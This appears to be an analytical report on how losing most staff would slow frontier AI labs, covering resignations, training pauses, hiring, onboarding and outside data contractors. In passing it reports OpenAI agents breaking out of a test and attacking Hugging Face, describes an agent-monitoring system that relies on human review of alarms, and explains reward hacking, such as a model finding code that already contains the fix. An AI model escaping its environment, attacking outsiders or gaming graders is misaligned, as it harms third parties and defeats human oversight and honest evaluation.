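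Murati founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, with Zoph and Schulman among the co-founders. In January 2026 Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI along with a colleague. A third co-founder had already gone to Meta, so the lab had lost three of its six original co-founders within a year. Its only product at the time was a service for customising models that other organisations had published. It had never released a frontier model, so its pace after the departures can't be compared with an earlier one.

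Two founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced in February 2026 that they were leaving, bringing the number of founders who had left to six of twelve. The company kept releasing new versions of its Grok models. But SpaceX had bought xAI that same month, and Musk said he had reorganised xAI to work faster and had parted with some people as a result. If xAI's models had then fallen behind, outsiders could not have told whether the cause was the departures, the merger or the problems that had led Musk to reorganise.

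Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after nearly 27 years to start a company, and several senior researchers left too, according to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Google was still updating its models frequently in December (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Four months is too short to show much about the effect of the departures, because a lab may settle a model's design well before releasing it.

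Release dates would be a poor measure even over a longer period. If a lab's pace fell by 10%, a model due in twelve months would arrive about six weeks late. Labs move release dates by that much for many reasons, and they can also release a weaker model on time.

Departures also tend to happen for reasons related to the research. People may leave because a project is failing, and the later slowdown would have happened anyway. If they leave because a project has succeeded and investors are offering them large sums to repeat it elsewhere, the lab may look healthy for a year after they go. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by studying early deaths, but no AI lab has data like theirs.

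### OpenAI's two-week training pause

In the training pauses of 2026, the researchers and their agents stayed, but the labs took away some of what they worked on, which is almost the reverse of a resignation. The pauses are the only cases here in which a lab with a lot of AI labour suffered a large interruption.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also initially stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the suspended jobs one by one to decide which could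 restart. A month after the incident, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI has not said how long those delays were. Liu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect later releases. A mass resignation would probably have the same delayed effect.

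On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, confining Astra, its unreleased model with possible hacking skills, to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning workloads that the company analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power in these workloads, and the total fell by only about 2%.

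The 85% figure applies only to the August restriction. After the July shutdown, reinforcement learning as a whole fell sharply because the problem affected the system that ran the training jobs, not just one model. Researchers could move their chips to other work only when they had some that could still run.

OpenAI kept its chips busy in August, but its research may still have slowed, because an experiment on an older model may teach the lab less about its next one. But more than half of the Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks, measured by chip use, had been tests of new security measures, so the restriction may have displaced less research than the 59.2% suggests. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per person running them reached a record in August. That record is also weak evidence of progress, because the company's supply of chips had grown a good deal since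 2025 and smaller experiments may have replaced larger ones.

The August figures suggest that research has many uses for its chips and can switch between them within days, which gives some support to the idea that a lab could survive without its staff. But OpenAI's researchers did the switching, and they knew which postponed experiments were worth running on an older model. In a lab without them, agents would have to find a good use for the computing power that the restriction freed, about 15% of the total in these workloads, and they might use it on experiments that nobody needed.

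Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is not a useful baseline for measuring how much the pause slowed OpenAI, because Fortune (2026) refers to a recent training pause at Anthropic too. Some people online also suspected that labs might use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs, and Liu points out that outsiders can hardly tell such pauses from genuine ones.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

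On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of pre-training its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). The delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments are continuing, and he expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

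*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group's model puts the median delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different delays, and the delay to one product is a bad measure of the delay to a distant goal. Anthropic's next model will probably be more than a month late. But the company's researchers and agents are still finding improvements, and a training run that starts in January can include those they find in December. By the time AI reaches a much higher level of capability, the company may have caught up almost completely.

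In this model, delaying the large run sets the lab back only a few days because research continues while the run waits. That estimate doesn't carry over to a mass resignation, which would harm the research that improves the following run, even if the current run could go ahead.

Lifland's other estimates suggest that much depends on AI labour. Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland's model, keeping this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These effects are far larger than that of the training delay, but the comparison is uneven because the waiting period would apply to each new model, while the training delay happens once.

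Another part of Anthropic's announcement is closer to a resignation. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas reports that in recent months the company had already moved dozens of others off those teams indefinitely.

Suppose the three teams had 500 people (an invented figure) before 100 of them moved, and AI labour replaced none of those who left. By Greenblatt's rule, the lab's pace would fall by about 8%. Over six weeks the lab would lose three days of progress, about the same as Lifland's estimate for the training delay. Over a year it would lose four weeks. The comparison illustrates why a lasting loss of people can slow a lab more than a conspicuous pause.

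The actual loss should be smaller than that, because agents can take over some of the work and employees who have changed teams can still answer questions. The company also chose who would move and could avoid taking everyone who understood the same system, whereas people who resign together don't plan around the lab's needs.

### How far the evidence applies to an automated lab

None of these cases combined the loss of nearly all staff with abundant AI labour. German universities and Twitter lost a large share of their people when no machine could do their work. OpenAI and Anthropic had plenty of agents in 2026 but kept the people who directed them. xAI and Google also had agents, but lost only a few people.

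An automated lab would probably lose less everyday work than the older cases suggest. When Twitter's engineers left, their duties went undone unless someone else took them over. In an automated lab, agents would keep watching training runs and fixing bugs. Twitter's four outages in a month may also be too pessimistic a guide for a lab whose agents can search all of its code for the cause of a failure.

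Past cases could understate the loss for tasks that only people can do. The fifth of Twitter's staff who remained spread themselves over all the work that the company still wanted done. In a lab with thousands of busy agents, the people who remain also have to handle the work that the agents send them, which doesn't shrink when colleagues leave.

OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A lab needs about 13 people working 40-hour weeks to keep one person from each team awake and on duty around the clock. A lab that kept a tenth of a large staff could manage that if the right people stayed, though every false alarm would take up more of their time. A lab that had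 lost everyone would have nobody to judge the alarm. It could have the system stop the work automatically, and lose research time to false alarms, or let another AI system decide.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it checks. A lab with a fixed supply of computing power can therefore run about a sixth less of the monitored work. A lab that relied on automated checks to replace its staff would probably need more of them, which would leave fewer chips for the agents taking over the staff's work.

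## How fast a lab could hire replacements

A lab that lost 90% of its staff would start recruiting at once, and its research would speed up again as replacements arrived and learned the work. The total delay would depend largely on how long hiring and training took.

### How many people labs have absorbed

Leading labs already hire quickly. Anthropic grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information) to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026).

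OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to 8,000 during 2026, as Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported in March. That would mean hiring about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. The Information's chart of OpenAI still listed 4,500 people in July, so either the company was behind its plan or the figure was out of date.

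Google DeepMind's headcount is harder to determine, perhaps because its boundary with the rest of Google is unclear. Woo's *Google DeepMind* put it at 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimated only 4,013 in March 2026, while TrueUp lists 7,000 without a date.

These totals include sales, legal and other staff. The data company Zeki Data has tracked researchers and engineers separately, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports its results.

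| Lab | Latest headcount | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires for each person who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,500 (July 2026) | 97% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | 152% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 5,600 (September 2025) | 27% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

The last two columns give a rough hiring rate, although they cover different periods. For every 100 researchers and engineers at the start of a year, OpenAI hired about 118 and lost 21, while Anthropic hired about 159 and lost seven. At that rate of 10 to 13 hires a month for every 100 staff, a lab might hope to replace a tenth of its original staff each month. For a company of 4,500, this would mean hiring 450 people a month, or 15 a day.

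But those labs had 100 people to interview and train newcomers, and after a mass resignation there would be ten. If the number of existing staff limits hiring, the lab's percentage growth is a better guide, and recovery takes much longer. Anthropic grew from 300 people to 5,300 in 33 months, or about 9% a month. A lab that grew at that rate from a tenth of its old headcount would reach 28% of it after a year and 48% after 18 months. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew even faster in 2023, from 85 people to 300. At that rate, the lab would still need about 22 months to return to its old headcount.

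The actual hiring speed probably lies between the two methods' estimates. A depleted lab would have money, computers and a famous name, which a young company of the same size lacks. Its agents could sort applications and set coding tests, but somebody would still have to decide whom to trust with the training system.

### Experienced people and capable people

Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. The count relies on public information and may be too low. But it includes many people who have never worked on one of the largest training runs, and nobody has published a count of those who have.

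If a lab with 2,000 research staff lost 1,800 of them and wanted equally experienced replacements, it would have to hire nearly one in ten of the people in Zeki's count who work at the other nine companies. Those companies would raise pay to keep their staff, and some would be hiring the lab's former staff at the same time.

Capable engineers are far more plentiful. The United States alone has around 1.7 million software developers, and labs do recruit from outside AI. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his staff were mostly recent graduates, doctoral students and people a few years out of university. DeepSeek still built models close to the best American ones, so most of the work can't require long experience at a leading lab.

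Automation makes the larger pool of capable engineers without frontier experience less useful, because they would mostly do work that agents already do well. The lab would most miss people with good research judgement, who come from the smaller pool with frontier experience, so its headcount could recover well before its research did.

The people who resigned would be the best replacements, because they already know the lab's systems. Researchers sometimes go back to former employers. For example, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she co-founded, in July 2026 and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI.

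### What the highest prices show

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was assembling a new group to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI in a deal that brought over Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the group. OpenAI reportedly responded that August by giving special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about a thousand researchers and engineers.

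Such payments attract people more reliably than they keep them. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. One researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion stayed only a year, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, and part of his team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was moving from Google to Anthropic, and two colleagues from his protein-folding project soon followed.

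A lab might pay $1 billion for a researcher even if losing that person would set it back only a week. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, revenue grows by about 2.9% a week. A researcher who put the company one week ahead of where it would otherwise have been would therefore add nearly $500 million in revenue a quarter, or $1 billion in about six months, before costs.

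Labs also pay top researchers for things other than research. Axios lists the ability to recruit other sought-after scientists as part of what top researchers offer. Some researchers are bargaining hard now because they expect AI to weaken their position later.

Average pay is more relevant to a mass resignation than the record packages are. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $106,920 per employee per month on pay, shares and benefits, which is not far below what a typical American software developer earns in a year. Replacing 90% of its staff on the same terms would cost about $1.5 billion a quarter, roughly what it had been paying the people who left. Anthropic would have much more trouble finding enough suitable people than paying them.

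### Contracts, secrets and visas

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids almost all non-compete clauses, which are contract terms that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. Most employees there can also resign without notice. A lab's staff could therefore quit and start at a rival the next day, but the lab could hire the rival's staff just as quickly.

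In Britain, where DeepMind is based, courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable, and employment contracts often require several months' notice. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff had non-competes lasting up to a year. A lab recruiting in London might have to wait up to a year for the people it most wanted.

Trade secret law in both places lets people take their general skills to a new job, but not confidential code, data or training recipes. California's courts won't keep someone out of a job merely for knowing secrets, but using stolen ones can be expensive for a company. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million to settle a case over self-driving technology. Apple is now suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. A lab that hired hundreds of people from its rivals in a few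 months would risk similar claims, and might have to keep some of the new hires off the projects they understood best.

Visas slow recruitment from abroad. Most companies share an annual limit of 85,000 new workers on the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Employers enter a lottery in March for jobs that start in October, so a candidate who misses it may wait more than a year. People already working in the United States on an H-1B can usually switch jobs as soon as the new employer files the paperwork, and the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability has no annual limit. In September 2025 the government announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers from abroad. The fee would deter many employers, but Anthropic spends more than that on an average employee in a month.

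Visa rules also affect who resigns. An H-1B worker who leaves a job generally has no more than 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. These workers have a strong reason to secure a job at a rival before they resign, and little time to wait for a dispute to end.

Security checks would add to the delay. Most lab jobs don't require a government clearance, which can take many months, but labs have to guard against spies and thieves, and a company replacing most of its staff in a hurry would be an obvious target. It could let new employees start with restricted access before their checks were finished, but they couldn't learn how a training system works until they were allowed to open it.

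### How long newcomers take to learn the job

No lab has published figures on how long its new researchers take to reach full output. The nearest measurements come from software projects. *Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) found that the number of tasks developers completed each month levelled off after a few months in small and medium projects and after up to a year in a large one. Adjusted for task difficulty, output kept rising for the whole three years of the study. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for routine work at a lab, but it is probably too short for learning to judge research directions; for comparison, nuclear weapons designers needed about five years to learn their work.

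The labs' growth suggests that new hires become useful fairly soon. If research and engineering staff grow by 97% a year, about half of them have been there for less than a year. If they grow by 152%, 60% have. OpenAI and Anthropic have made rapid progress with a workforce like that, though their new hires had plenty of experienced colleagues nearby.

AI assistants can shorten the time it takes to learn some jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI system that suggested replies. Workers with two months' experience who used the system did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The system had learned from records of past conversations, so it passed on some of what the best workers knew.

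A lab's agents could help a new engineer in the same way, but they couldn't explain decisions whose reasons nobody recorded. New engineers may also look productive before they understand the system they are changing, because they can deploy code an agent wrote.

### Eighteen months of rebuilding

Suppose 90% of a lab's staff leave, and the lab hires a tenth of its original headcount at the start of each month, beginning immediately. Each hire's output rises steadily from zero on the first day to its full level after six months. Staff capacity is the amount of work the staff can do, relative to before the resignation.

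The next table tracks two labs, one with no AI labour and one with 30 times as much AI labour as human labour and a human-only share of 10%. Research pace follows Greenblatt's rule, with the harmonic average for the second lab.

| End of month | Headcount | Staff capacity (one block is 10%) | Pace with no AI labour | Pace with AI labour 30 times staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | █ 10% | 52% | 67% |
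| 3 | 40% | ██ 20% | 61% | 78% |
| 6 | 70% | ████▌ 45% | 76% | 90% |
| 9 | 100% | ███████▌ 75% | 90% | 97% |
| 12 | 100% | █████████▌ 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 15 | 100% | ██████████ 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 100% | ██████████ 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lab fills its last vacancy at the start of the ninth month and regains its full staff capacity after 14 months. By then, a lab with no AI labour is 2.9 months behind where it would have been, and one with plenty of AI labour is about 1.5 months behind. Labs in late 2026 would probably be closer to 2.9 months behind, because people still seem to do well over 10% of the research.

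Several of these assumptions are generous. Few replacements could start on the first day, because of interviews, notice periods and visas. Each month before the first replacement arrives adds about half a month to the delay for the lab with no AI labour, and a third of a month for the lab with AI labour.

Newcomers also take up other people's time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, warned in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose each hire needs a quarter of an experienced colleague's time for the first three months. At the end of the second month, staff capacity is no higher than it was just after the resignation. In the third month, there are three newcomers for every person who stayed, and they take up three-quarters of that person's time, so capacity at the end of that month is 12.5% instead of 20%. The lab might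 do better to hire fewer people at first.

If the replacements never become as good as their predecessors, the lab keeps falling further behind. When they are only 80% as good, the lab with no AI labour settles at 82% of its former staff capacity and 93% of its former pace, so it loses another month every 14 or 15 months. A lab that could fill its posts only with less experienced people might keep losing time in this way even after it no longer looked short-staffed.

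### Why the reason for leaving matters

If people resign over pay, the lab can offer them more money to come back. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company has $131 billion on hand. Doubling everyone's pay would cost an extra $1.7 billion a quarter, so that money could cover the increase for about 19 years. Suppose a lab settles after a month, eight in ten of those who left come back and are fully productive from the first day, and the lab replaces the others at the usual rate of up to a tenth of its original headcount a month.

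A protest is harder to settle because, if staff leave over what they see as dangerous or dishonest behavior by the lab, many applicants will have the same doubts. Higher pay may mainly attract the people least bothered by that behavior. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. Suppose the protest halves the hiring rate and nobody who left returns.

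| Cause | Staff capacity after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Delay with no AI labour | Delay with AI labour 30 times staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay dispute, settled after a month | 96% | 100% | 100% | 3 weeks | 12 days |
| Steady hiring, nobody returns | 45% | 95% | 100% | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| Protest, hiring at half the rate | 28% | 58% | 88% | 4.8 months | 2.5 months |

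The hiring rates and the share who return are guesses, but the gap between three weeks and nearly five months is large enough that it would remain even if those guesses were considerably wrong. In this example, settling the dispute saves more time than having 30 times as much AI labour as human labour.

A lab would have to settle quickly with the staff who resigned, because they would be expensive to win back once they had accepted shares in a new employer and started work there with their old colleagues. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Nolan. Groups also follow their leaders, so persuading one respected team leader to return might bring back much of the team, while losing a leader who had stayed might lead others to leave.

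A protest can end as fast as a pay dispute if the leaders give way, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. But if staff resign because they want the lab to slow down, agreeing to their demand won't restore its old pace. The lab would have to choose between keeping its experienced staff and controlling the slowdown, and accepting a longer slowdown while it looked for people who didn't share their objections.

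## Expert feedback and data work from people outside the lab

Some of the people who contribute to a lab's models are outside contractors, whom the lab would not have to replace after a mass resignation. They write examples for the models to imitate, grade the models' answers and build problems for them to practise on. They work through suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, whose contracts with the lab would survive the resignations. About 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week, according to *你可能會是下個目標* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine. That is more than six times as many people as OpenAI employs.

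Outside experts' work goes into post-training, which has been very important to recent progress. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from post-training and more computing power for reinforcement learning. A lab that ran out of new practice problems would make less of this kind of progress, even if its chips and agents kept running.

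### From a lab's request to training data

A lab usually orders data after finding a weakness in its model. If the model is poor at chemistry, the lab asks a supplier for chemistry data, and the supplier looks for chemists. At Mercor, applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer, and those hired install software that monitors their computers. They produce a batch of data, other workers review it, and the supplier sends it to the lab. The project then pauses while the lab finds out how the data affects the model. Afterwards the lab may order more, change the instructions, ask for organic chemists only, or end the project.

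The chemists' work depends on how the lab plans to train the model. For preference ratings, a worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The lab uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the main model to write answers that the second one scores highly. This helped make chatbots fluent, but Dzieza reports that it also made them better at sounding clever than at being reliable.

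In an expert demonstration, a worker writes an ideal answer and sometimes explains each step that led to it, written as if the chatbot were thinking to itself. The model learns to imitate both. OpenAI has reportedly used Juilliard students to teach a model to compose music and former investment bankers to teach it entry-level Wall Street work (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025).

A grading rubric is a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A lawyer writing one might require a memo to name the right statute, give the filing deadline and mention an exception. An AI system can then mark thousands of attempts against the lawyer's list. Labs often want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, so the expert first has to find a request where the model fails.

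A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and suppliers about the business of supplying these environments for Epoch AI in 2026. In one of their examples, a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb's website, and a program checks its answer. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces what it did in the successful ones.

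The model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, so several buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a lab may discard the task for harder ones. A lab therefore can't rely on its old tasks for long, because they stop being useful as its models improve.

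### What labs pay

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (Qiezi, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. About two-thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. The median rate that suppliers advertised in early December was $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. If Mercor paid that rate on average, it bought about 8 million hours of work in six months, equivalent to the work of almost 8,000 full-time employees.

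Most of these people work part-time, and their pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, while thousands of people tagged Instagram videos through Mercor for $16 an hour. The prices of environments and tasks below come from Barber and Denain.

| What the lab pays for | Typical price |
|---|---|
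| An hour of a contractor's time | $35 to $150 |
| One reinforcement learning task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Computing power to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data made by people, according to a Time investigation cited in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025). In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than that on environments alone over the following year. One billion dollars is about 5% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026, so a lab that had just stopped paying most of its staff could easily afford to keep its contractors.

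### Who tells the contractors what to do

The lab would have more trouble directing outside contractors. Its staff have to notice that the model is weak at, for example, chemistry, describe the data that would help, reject bad batches and decide after each one whether to continue. Suppliers would struggle to make these decisions because labs tell them little. Managers at Mercor refer to the lab only as "the client", and a senior employee at another large supplier told Dzieza that labs want to keep suppliers uninformed. Since projects already pause after each batch, many contractors could be idle within weeks of a mass resignation, waiting for instructions.

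Checking the work is harder than commissioning it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Suppliers usually have to revise a grader many times to guard against this. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is.

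Faulty tasks cost a lab more than their purchase price. If a lab buys 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each and 3,000 are faulty, it wastes $3 million on those tasks and another $7.2 million on the computing power to train on them. Training on them may also teach the model to cheat.

Some of the people who make the data are lab employees. One founder reported that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. Labs do this to avoid paying suppliers' margins, to keep their priorities secret, and because they know some fields, including AI research, better than outsiders do. A mass resignation would therefore remove many of the people best able to write practice problems in AI research.

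The task model gives a rough idea of how much the remaining contractors would help the lab with 30 times as much AI labour as human labour and a human-only share of 10%. If contractors do a quarter of the human-only work and carry on with their own tasks after nine-tenths of the staff resign, the lab keeps 71% of its pace, compared with 67% if staff had done all the human-only work. The contractors make so little difference because the staff's tasks are still short of labour. If contractors could switch to those tasks and do them equally well, the lab would keep 86%, but a chemist who writes rubrics can't usually take over a training system. The quarter is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that somebody keeps giving the contractors useful instructions.

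Agents could probably do some of that. They can run the lab's tests, find the subjects in which the model does worst and draft an order. Suppliers could also take on more. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive explains that the company already tests AI agents for ordinary companies, finds where they fall short and provides data to improve them. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so its management may already depend heavily on AI.

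A lab without staff could buy the same service, but it would have to show the supplier much of what it now keeps secret, and a security breach at the supplier could expose it. Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a breach in 2026, and Meta had still not resumed the work in July, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

### How much of this work AI can do

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and coding, labs have partly escaped this limit with synthetic data, which AI systems make themselves, such as a model's own successful attempts at a problem. Once the lab has a good stock of problems, it needs few human graders, because a computer can check a numerical answer or run a program's tests. Checking is less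 complete for code than for arithmetic, because some solutions that pass the tests are much better engineered than others.

Where a computer can't check the answer, another AI system can sometimes replace the human rater. In a 2023 experiment at Google, Harrison Lee and colleagues trained one model on people's preference ratings and another on an AI system's. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model trained without either kind of rating 73% of the time, and the second model's 71% of the time. In conversations designed to draw out harmful replies, judges found 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI ratings, compared with 76% from the model trained on human ratings.

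For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. An AI grader that applied the rubrics agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Physicians could improve on answers from OpenAI's models of September 2024, but not on answers from its models of April 2025. On this test, models had caught up with physicians at writing ideal answers, but physicians still had to decide what those answers should contain.

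Agents can write training data too, as they did in Anthropic's August experiment on removing bad behaviour from models. But models can get worse if they train on too much AI-generated text, so suppliers forbid their workers to use chatbots. Some workers use them anyway. After Mercor cut the target time for one task from eight hours to three and a half, a retail expert asked two chatbots how to write a request that they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the text sound human. Labs may therefore depend less on purely human work than you would guess from their spending, though they may not know which parts of the data a machine wrote.

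Experts also run out of things to teach a model. In late 2025, a linguist who had been writing rubrics for a year found that the model no longer failed on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. He went from writing three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended.

Other fields will need people for longer. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may have to rely on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive than a software test. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, says that in messy everyday tasks, people often can't write down the goal in advance and recognise good work only after seeing it. People's preferences for chatbots are also partly a matter of taste, and they change. A lab can learn some of this from its users, though, and the coding company Cursor can already build training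 tasks from its users' data.

Public tests are also missing for much of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task with at least five public test questions. Coverage is much better in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) than in science (15 of 60) or among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor profits from filling such gaps, and the map leaves out labs' private tests, but the contrast between computing and healthcare is too large to dismiss.

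Agents can test a change to a training method without asking a doctor or a lawyer, so a shortage of expert data would hold back the lab's products in medicine or law before it slowed research into better training methods. The contractors would still matter for the next model's range of skills, but they are unlikely to limit the pace of a lab that has lost its staff, because the lab would sooner run short of people who can judge what data it needs.

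### Whether the contractors could stop work themselves

The contractors outnumber the staff, but they would find it much harder to organise a walkout. OpenAI's employees knew each other and knew whom they were threatening when they signed their letter in 2023. Contractors often don't know which lab they are working for. If they find out, their agreements forbid them to tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. When Mercor moved thousands of people from the video-tagging project to an identical one, it stopped them from sending each other direct messages.

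It also cut their pay from $21 an hour to $16. Workers complained bitterly, but thousands joined the new project. Many can't afford to refuse. About 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance, according to a study that Futurism describes. Suppliers can replace workers quickly because they don't pay contractors who are waiting for work. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads.

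By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions in six months against the data supplier Mercor, arguing that it controls them so closely that they are really employees. A win could bring them overtime pay and other protections, and would make the data more expensive. The economist Daron Acemoglu suggests union-like organisations that would own data collectively and stop companies from playing workers off against each other. Even then, a supplier could recruit in other countries, since most of the work is remote.

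A supplier could halt more work than any group of contractors, but a supplier like Mercor, which gets nine-tenths of its revenue from AI developers, would risk its own survival by doing so. The lab could also turn to a competitor. When Meta suspended its work with Mercor, for example, it could turn to Scale AI, in which it had invested the year before.

Specialists have more power when few others can do their work. If only a few hundred people can write problems in some branch of biology that a model still can't solve, a supplier can't replace them in a week. Their refusal to work would delay the model's progress in that branch, but the lab's work on training methods, coding and mathematics would continue.

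## Forecasts of when staff stop mattering to the pace

In late 2026, people still seem to do at least a fifth of the research at leading labs, so a mass resignation would slow those labs a good deal. That share is falling, and at some point a lab could lose nine-tenths of its staff and slow by less than 10%. None of the standard forecasts gives a date for that point. Forecasters predict when AI will reach other milestones, some of which are much closer to that point than others.

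### The nearest milestones

The earliest milestone covers only coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers might still be useful, since the definition only requires AI to be more valuable than they are. If coding takes half of researchers' time, as Kwa assumed, people could still be doing the other half of the research. A lab in that position would keep only 52% to 55% of its pace after losing nine-tenths of its staff.

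Ryan Greenblatt also forecasts AI R&D parity, when AI systems without people would make progress as fast as people without AI. Staff would still matter at that point, because a real lab has both people and AI. Suppose each alone supplies one unit of labour and either can do any task. Together they supply two units, and losing nine-tenths of the staff leaves 1.1. By Greenblatt's rule, the pace would fall to 81% of its previous level. For the pace to fall by only 10%, AI would have to supply about 2.5 times as much labour as the full staff.

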